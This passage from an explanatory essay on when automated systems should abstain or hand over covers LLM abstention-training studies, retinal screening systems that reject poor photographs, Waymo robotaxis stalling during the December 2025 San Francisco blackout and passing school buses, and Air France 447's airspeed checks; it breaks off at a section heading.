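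Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with a simpler prompt that stated a required confidence threshold t and gave two examples. They scored responses by the rule of Kalai and colleagues, scaled so that a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Its average score was −0.14, worse than if it had always abstained. This shows that stating a threshold is not always enough, but it doesn't refute I-CALM, because the prompt did not ask for the model's confidence.

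### Better answers or better abstentions

In October 2026, researchers disagreed about what training a model to abstain improves. Zhang and colleagues argue that it mainly improves the model's answers. To show this, they compare methods at the same coverage, so that none looks better merely because it answers fewer questions.

They then distinguish between reducing errors by answering more questions correctly and reducing them by withholding more wrong answers. The table applies this distinction to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using their percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

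| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld, originally wrong | Withheld, originally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no abstention | 602 | 398 | 0 | 0 |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 566 | 161 | 237 | 36 |
| TruthRL | 609 | 118 | 235 | 38 |

TruthRL gave 43 fewer wrong answers than the original model with a cut-off, although it declined to answer slightly fewer of the questions the original model had got wrong. Its advantage came from answering about 45 more questions correctly after training. Across three models and three datasets, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy.

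If better answers explain the difference, training for accuracy alone and adding a confidence cut-off afterwards should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS. With a probe as the confidence score, TAPS had an error rate on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average gain came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.30 points higher on average. TAPS's advantage was larger over R-Tuning, at 8.1 points, and over another method, UCPO, at 9.4 points.

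This is good evidence that people have given abstention training too much credit on factual questions. But the decomposition counts withholding an answer as justified if the original model got the question wrong, even if the trained model would have got it right. All the questions had answers, so the experiments don't show which approach is better when a fact is missing.

The results of Terven and colleagues also favour a separate check. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy, called a selector, to predict whether each answer was right. On TriviaQA, the model answered 30.9% of the questions with the selector and 20.2% with a calibrated P(True) cut-off. The error rate among those answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the cut-off. Their changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent improvement across three repetitions, although those runs took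 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for the selectors.

One possible reason they give is that their training method compares several responses to the same question. If none of them abstains, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison cancels out the penalty. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions on which some responses abstain.

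Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence for training a model to decide when to abstain. They compared GracefulRL with a model trained to solve problems and state its confidence accurately, which abstained when that confidence fell below a cut-off. GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones at every level of caution. However, they did not test a probe or semantic entropy, or measure how much of the improvement came from better answering and how much from better abstaining. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

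The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Working through a maths problem can give a model more signs that it is stuck than recalling a name does. Minesweeper, a game in which the player must decide before every move whether to risk hitting a mine, has no single final answer to score. Rewarding safe play raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%.

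### Right answers lost to abstention

Terven and colleagues' results show how many questions each approach answers correctly. The table gives averages per 100 TriviaQA questions over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, calculated from coverage and error rates.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| P(True) cut-off, uncalibrated | 45.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
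| P(True) cut-off, calibrated | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Calibrating P(True) removed about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 30 right ones. At the 0.85 threshold, the calibrated cut-off accepted only two of 2,000 answers. The selector gave 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the calibrated cut-off, with about the same number of errors, so many of the cut-off's abstentions were unnecessary.

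The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, because its confidence had been calibrated on TriviaQA. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, which put its score slightly below that of always abstaining. Some of these errors came from strict automatic marking. A person reviewed a sample of responses from both datasets with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these marks brought the selector's NQ-Open score closer to zero, but still didn't show that answering was better than abstaining.

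The methods also differ in how easily someone can change the balance later. With a separate score, an engineer can move the cut-off without retraining. If Dong and Shinnou's bounds are calculated as their theorem requires, they hold for all the listed cut-offs at once, so a company can later choose a different error limit without collecting new data.

TruthRL is much harder to adjust, even by retraining. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of −0.5 should make a model answer whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right. A reward of 0.5 should raise that threshold to 75%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the highest abstention reward produced the highest coverage. Adding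 a cut-off to a TruthRL model can only make it answer fewer questions, because it produces no answers to the questions it already declines.

GracefulRL avoids this problem by training the model to follow several instructions, so a user can choose among five levels of caution after training. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Terven and colleagues, putting a numerical threshold in the prompt was less effective. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points in a model whose rewards depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 points in one whose rewards did not.

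## Eye screening systems that reject poor images

When an eye screening system abstains, the patient may have to take a day off work and travel to a hospital, which is a much greater burden than an unanswered trivia question.

These systems look for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the disease early, but patients may not notice any symptoms at that stage. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, usually every year, and refer anyone with signs of serious disease to an eye specialist. According to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, more than half of people with diabetes miss the yearly examination even in developed countries. Systems that read the photographs automatically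 could make screening available in clinics without a specialist.

Some photographs are too blurred, dark or incomplete to read. The cause may be the camera, the lighting, a small pupil or a cataract (a clouding of the lens). The earliest visible signs of the disease are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which blur can easily hide, so a poor photograph with no visible signs is weak evidence that the eye is healthy. "Insufficient quality" therefore means that there is insufficient data about this patient's eye, which a better photograph will often supply.

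### The quality check

A disease classifier, like the shelter's classifier for cats and dogs, returns one of its classes for any photograph. Engineers can put a second program in front of it that only checks whether the photograph is good enough. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a system with such a quality classifier, trained on more than 17,000 photographs that people had labelled gradable or ungradable under expert supervision. Labellers judged each photograph on focus, clarity, stray marks and whether the macula, the centre of the retina, was visible. At least 80% of the image also had to be gradable.

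Like the constraints on flight data, this check uses only the input, so it will pass a sharp photograph that the classifier gets wrong. It can also be too strict, since a blurred photograph that shows one large bleed may justify a referral even though it couldn't rule out disease.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

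Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography received four hours of training. The procedure for each patient was as follows:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. The quality program checks focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view.
3. If the photographs fail, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If they still fail, the operator gives the patient eye drops that widen the pupils and makes up to three more attempts.
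5. If the photographs pass, the diagnostic program reports whether it has detected disease. Otherwise the final result is "insufficient quality".

Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them. The trial compared the system's results with these grades. It defined "disease" as retinopathy that was more than mild, or any swelling of the macula.

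Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system clears. In the trial, IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

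Of the 852 patients with a complete reference grading, 819 received a result, a coverage of 96.1%. This depended heavily on retakes, since only 64.7% of patients passed on the first attempt and 23.6% needed the drops. Most rejections delayed the result by about half an hour at most, because the operator could supply the missing data on the spot.

The quality check can't detect disease outside the frame. The reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one likely reason sensitivity was lower than the 97% measured in an earlier laboratory test.

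Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and Aeye-DS as the systems cleared in the United States.

### Counting the patients without a result

The published sensitivity and specificity leave out the 33 patients who had a reference grading but no result from IDx-DR, ten of whom had the disease. Including them gives 208 patients with the disease and 644 without it. The table uses the raw counts, without the trial's statistical adjustment.

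| Treatment of the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as wrong results | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The second row is the strictest, and its sensitivity is below the trial's target of 85%. The third row is closer to practice if the clinic refers everyone without a result. Sensitivity then rises slightly, but only if the ten patients with disease keep their appointments.

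Abràmoff and colleagues also give a worst case, with sensitivity of 80.7% and specificity of 89.8%. But it assumes that the system was wrong about every one of 40 other patients, who lacked a complete reference grading.

Disease was somewhat more common among the 33 patients without a result (30%) than among those with one (24%), but 33 patients are too few to show that the difference is real. Clouded lenses clearly made a difference, since 48% of the 73 patients whom the analysis left out for either reason had a lens that was clouded or that the readers couldn't grade, compared with 10% of the others. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) summarises a study of 1,052 patients in which 45% needed drops and 91.7% had gradable photographs afterwards. Older patients were more likely to need the drops and more likely to have ungradable photographs even with them, so abstention was again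 unequal between groups.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that, in routine use, every sensitivity and specificity also fell when the researchers included patients with no photograph or a "not analyzable" result. Many studies never make this calculation. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies of screening in poorer countries excluded ungradable images from their results.

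### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 specialise in the retina. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

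*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used a screening system developed by Google. Before the system arrived, the nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. If an eye looked normal to the nurse, the picture was usually sent in a batch with several weeks' worth of others, and the reply took another week or two. Google's system could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes, and its accuracy had been above 90% in earlier tests.

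MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that Google's eye screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, adds that some clinics left the ceiling lights on, which made the photographs worse. One nurse who couldn't get one clear picture of a retina took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis based on both.

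This rate isn't directly comparable with the 4% of patients who got no result from IDx-DR, because it is a share of images, while the IDx-DR figure is a share of patients after up to six attempts and eye drops.

Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or with little time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some nurses retook or edited pictures to get them accepted. Retakes were slow because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours. Ng's letter reports that some patients avoided the system because its result might send them straight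 to a hospital.

For a patient with a slightly blurred photograph, automatic referral could be worse than the old procedure. A remote specialist might have been able to read the picture, so the patient would have waited longer but might not have had to travel. The research team later kept the system's rejection of poor images but changed what happened next. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of the study automatically referring these patients.

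The team also considered letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. Most of the nurses told Beede and colleagues that they were comfortable judging whether retinopathy was present but didn't know how to determine its severity.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study that screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its readings. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

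In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, but this figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the macula, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many referrals were due to poor photographs. In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe two of the hoped-for benefits as "implied but unproven". One was that patients who get an immediate result would be more likely to keep their appointments, and the other was that the system would judge ungradable images more objectively than busy staff. They add that specialist care may not be available after a referral, however accurate the system is.

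### Rejection rates elsewhere

Rejection rates vary widely in practice. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, found rates from 3% to 24% in several studies. In another study, the system rejected 36% of the images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. Of every 100 images taken, the system rejected at least 20 that the ophthalmologist could read. Some of these rejections may still have been justified, because the disease classifier might have misread images that a doctor could interpret.

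The equipment accounts for some of the variation. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the share of gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras without eye drops.

Systems can also reject patients who have too few images. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR could not analyse 7.8% of patients because of missing images, compared with 5.7% for a system called RetCAD. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, while RetCAD accepts between one and eight images and can assess a single eye. A program can check the number of images exactly, unlike their quality, but IDx-DR's requirement excludes patients who have only one eye, however clear their photographs are.

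A very low rejection rate can mean that a system is grading images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a system on 686 eyes at a community health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of them ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The system rejected only four of those 50, none with a cataract. It graded the other 46, and nobody could tell from the photographs whether those grades were right.

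### The trade-off for 1,000 patients

A clinic has to decide what to do with photographs that fail the check. In an example with invented numbers, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. Photographs are good for 800 patients and poor for the other 200. Disease is equally common in both groups, so 40 of the 200 patients with poor photographs have it.

The choice affects only those 200 patients. If the system grades their photographs anyway, it detects 60% of the cases of disease and wrongly flags 20% of the patients without it. After a positive result, 75% of patients go to the hospital, compared with 50% of those who know only that their photograph was poor.

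As a third option, the clinic can send the poor photographs to a remote specialist, who reads 160 of them correctly and refers the patients with disease. The clinic refers the remaining 40 patients without a result. In the table, "healthy" means free of disease that needs a specialist.

| Outcome among the 200 patients | Grade anyway | Reject and refer | Remote specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have disease and reach the hospital | 18 | 20 | 28 |
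| Have disease but miss the appointment | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Have disease but are told they are clear | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Are healthy but get a referral | 32 | 160 | 32 |
| Are healthy and make the trip | 24 | 80 | 16 |

Rejecting the photographs gets only two more patients with disease to the hospital than grading them does, and it causes 56 more unnecessary trips. It also uses 100 hospital appointments instead of 42, a serious burden where specialists are scarce. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule depends here on how many patients keep their appointments. If fewer than 45% of patients with rejected photographs kept theirs, rejection would get fewer patients with disease to the hospital than grading every photograph would.

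But counting only the patients who reach the hospital makes grading look better than it is. A nurse can telephone patients who missed an appointment, but the 16 patients with a false all-clear have no reason to seek help before their next screening. A referral may also help a patient whose photograph was poor because of a cataract, since a surgeon can treat the cataract.

The comparison also depends on how well the system reads poor photographs. If it detected disease in 80% of the affected patients instead of 60%, grading would get 24 patients with disease to the hospital, four more than rejection. Studies that exclude ungradable images don't measure this detection rate. A clinic could estimate it by comparing the system's unused answers for rejected photographs with the results of the specialist's later examinations.

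The remote specialist does best in this example partly because we assume that patients are as likely to go to the hospital after a delayed result as after an immediate one. If only half of the patients went after waiting weeks for a positive result, 20 patients with disease would get there, the same number as with automatic referral, but only 16 healthy patients would go, instead of 80.

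## Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A patient can go home while a remote specialist studies a rejected eye photograph, but a driverless taxi that stops at a junction to request human help needs a quick reply because it may stay in the road until one comes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many taxis requested help at about the same time that the people responding fell behind.

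The taxis belong to Waymo, which is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. When a car is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026), or about one agent for every 43 cars. An airliner's autopilot, by comparison, hands over to pilots who are already in the cockpit. Waymo's agents advise the car but don't steer it, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

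Waymo programs its cars to treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also abstains and hands the decision to an agent, requesting confirmation that it is safe to go and waiting for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the power cut, Waymo says that these requests date from its early deployment and that it is now adapting them to its current scale.

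### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Most of the information about the cars comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one in January, and the city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The last row of the table comes from text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

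| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
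| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The 2:20 pm incident doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the city's filing gives no reason why that car was in the way. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the evening surge resulted from the scale of the blackout and the system's cautious approach to fully dark signals.

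Waymo waited to suspend service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It had also relied on estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic.

### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. That is about 1.9 stops per car and at least 53 hours stationary in total. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the number of stops as "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", almost twice the number of cars in the area.

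Some of these cars were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle rather than stopped at a dark signal. Waymo says it isn't always possible to tell from the log whether a car needed help, so the number of needless abstentions is unknown.

Waymo wrote in a blog post that its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a figure missing from its CPUC filing. Waymo didn't say in the post how many of those crossings followed a reply from an agent, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 wouldn't give the share of dark signals at which a car got stuck.

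More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone fetching the car. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's staff or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved a car twice. The city's records show that first responders moved at least four cars. The city thinks even this is an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

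A few of the stops had serious effects. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. In seven of the reported incidents, cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

SFMTA blames Waymo for only part of the disruption. The power cut would have caused gridlock even without driverless cars. The emergency number received 3,978 calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785, and most had nothing to do with the cars.

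### Why the agents fell behind

A simple calculation shows how a team that is large enough on an ordinary day can fail within minutes. The number of agents needed to keep up is

requests per minute × minutes per request

Waymo's filing gives neither of these quantities for 20 December, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 800 cars together send 2 requests a minute and each request takes an agent 2 minutes, so that 4 agents are busy on average. The company puts 8 on duty to allow for busy moments. If the cars send their requests independently, only about 6% of requests have to wait. If the power then fails, suppose the cars send ten times as many requests.

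| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 2 | 20 |
| Minutes per request | 2 | 2 |
| Agents needed | 4 | 40 |
| Agents on duty | 8 | 8 |
| Requests answered per minute | 2 | 4 |
| Growth of the backlog at first | None | 16 per minute |

After ten minutes, about 140 cars are standing still, and the next car to ask will wait more than half an hour. (The number is slightly below 160 because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests.)

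Having twice as many agents as the average requires is generous if requests for help are independent. If an average of 4 cars need help at any moment for unrelated reasons, the chance that 40 need it at once is less than 1 in 10²⁵. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason, so this calculation no longer applies. A staffing plan based on ordinary days would not reveal that risk.

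The cars all lacked the same fact, that the power was out across the district, so one answer could have served many of them. Instead, agents answered each car separately and handled essentially the same question repeatedly.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent clears the second car in a line before the first, neither car moves. Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests, on top of the shortage of agents, may have lengthened the delays.

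### The cost of waiting in the road

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, but on 20 December the delay from abstaining grew as more cars abstained. Suppose a wrong decision at a dark junction is as bad as 500 minutes of delay. If a reply takes 1 minute, the threshold for going without asking is 1 − 1/500, or 99.8%, so a car that is 97% sure it can go should ask. If a reply takes 35 minutes, the threshold falls to 1 − 35/500, or 93%, and the same car should go.

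Even this doesn't account for an ambulance behind the car. But if a company's cars took more risks whenever its agents were busy, the company would have a reason to employ fewer agents.

It would be better for the car to wait somewhere harmless, so that abstaining does less harm without allowing more errors. Smith argues that where a car stops should affect how regulators classify it. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. Smith thinks a car that just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3.

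The stopped cars also overloaded a second handover, the telephone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an emergency in June 2025, they had already made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. From July 2026, a California law required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

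### The software change

Waymo has since made two changes aimed at the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there information they lacked during the power cut. Jain told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

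In the queue example, preventing nine out of ten requests would bring the rate back to 2 a minute, and 8 agents would be enough again. That seems more practical than keeping another 32 people ready for a rare event. But staff have to mark the region quickly, and on 20 December nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

The change also removes a check, which is safe if the agents nearly always told the cars to go. Waymo's public accounts don't include how often an agent told a car to stay. The change would not help if a disaster also took down the mobile network, because the cars might then receive neither the blackout warning nor replies from agents.

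No later power cut of similar size appears to have tested the new software. Waymo's cars have since blocked traffic in large numbers, but for other reasons. In July 2026, some ran out of battery power in holiday gridlock (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A blackout warning would not have helped in either case. A large fleet needs a plan for whatever stops many cars at once, including causes nobody has anticipated.

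### Passing stopped school buses

Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake around school buses, driving on when they should have waited. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a report that a Waymo car had failed to do so.

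Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way, so they drove past it. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

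By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed new software that no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. A fixed rule against moving while a bus has its stop arm out would have had the same effect, but only if the car recognised the arm. Rules that depend on a detector usually have this weakness.

The new software did not end the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

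At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

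Here the car was right to stop and ask, but the agent gave the wrong answer. Having enough agents wouldn't have helped. In general, asking improves the decision only if the agent is more reliable than the car. If agents misjudge one such scene in twenty, they can help a car that is 90% sure of what it sees, but a car that is 97% sure does better on its own. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". The wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore ask a second agent to confirm every "No".

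As a simpler safeguard, the Austin schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up or dropped off. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Its cars committed more violations afterwards, so that confidence seems misplaced.

Waymo has accepted similar limits in bad weather. In May 2026, it recalled software because a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down and still drive into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service until it had a permanent remedy. In effect, the service now abstains in some conditions because individual cars don't do so reliably.

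### The safety record and the critics

Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, but a difference that large would matter far more to most road users than an occasional blocked junction. Human drivers don't set a high standard around school buses either, as five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin that morning had human drivers.

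But crash rates leave out some of what the critics object to, such as a car delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Rates from millions of ordinary miles are also little help in predicting what would happen in an earthquake, when every car in the city might need help at once.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Senator Ed Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

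Critics have also objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Jain told the hearing that their location had made no difference during the blackout. That is plausible, since the problem was a shortage of agents, and the wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan.

The city wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on the plans and test them in joint exercises. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

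Outsiders can't easily judge that claim. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo later released the total, but at the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Without the length and location of each stop, the city can't work out which streets the cars would block in the next emergency.

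## Aircraft control with false sensor readings

Two aircraft systems, neither of them a neural network, responded differently to false sensor data. The autopilot of the Airbus A330 that flew as Air France flight 447 in 2009 disconnected when the sensor readings stopped agreeing. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted on a false reading in each of the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Official investigators documented the results.

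A Waymo car can stop and wait for an answer when its system is uncertain, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If the system controlling the aircraft abstains, someone or something else must take over at once.

### How the A330 checked its airspeed

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, explains how the aircraft measured its speed. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. Computers calculate the speed from these two pressures. If ice crystals block the probe, its reading drops towards the surrounding pressure, and the calculated speed drops too. In one of BEA's examples, an aircraft flying at 272 knots displays a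 speed of 97 knots and an altitude about 300 feet too low. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The A330 had three separate speed measurements, which its flight control computers combined as follows:

1. Normally, they use the middle one of the three speeds.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the others.
3. If the remaining two then differ too much, they reject both.

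Suppose the three speeds are 272, 270 and 90 knots. The computers reject the 90 and use 271. If the second speed then drops to 120, the two remaining readings conflict and aren't enough to identify the wrong one, so the computers reject both, even though 272 is still right. The computers that run the autopilot make a similar comparison and need at least two valid sources.

Two of an aircraft's three speed readings dropped almost together at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The third reading dropped about two seconds later, and the automatic thrust control also disconnected.

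The pilots also lost the A330's stall protection. Normally, the aircraft's computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Above a certain angle, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. With this limit, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they removed the limit and left only a stall warning. The aircraft also responded differently when the pilot moved the stick sideways.

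### The handover on flight 447

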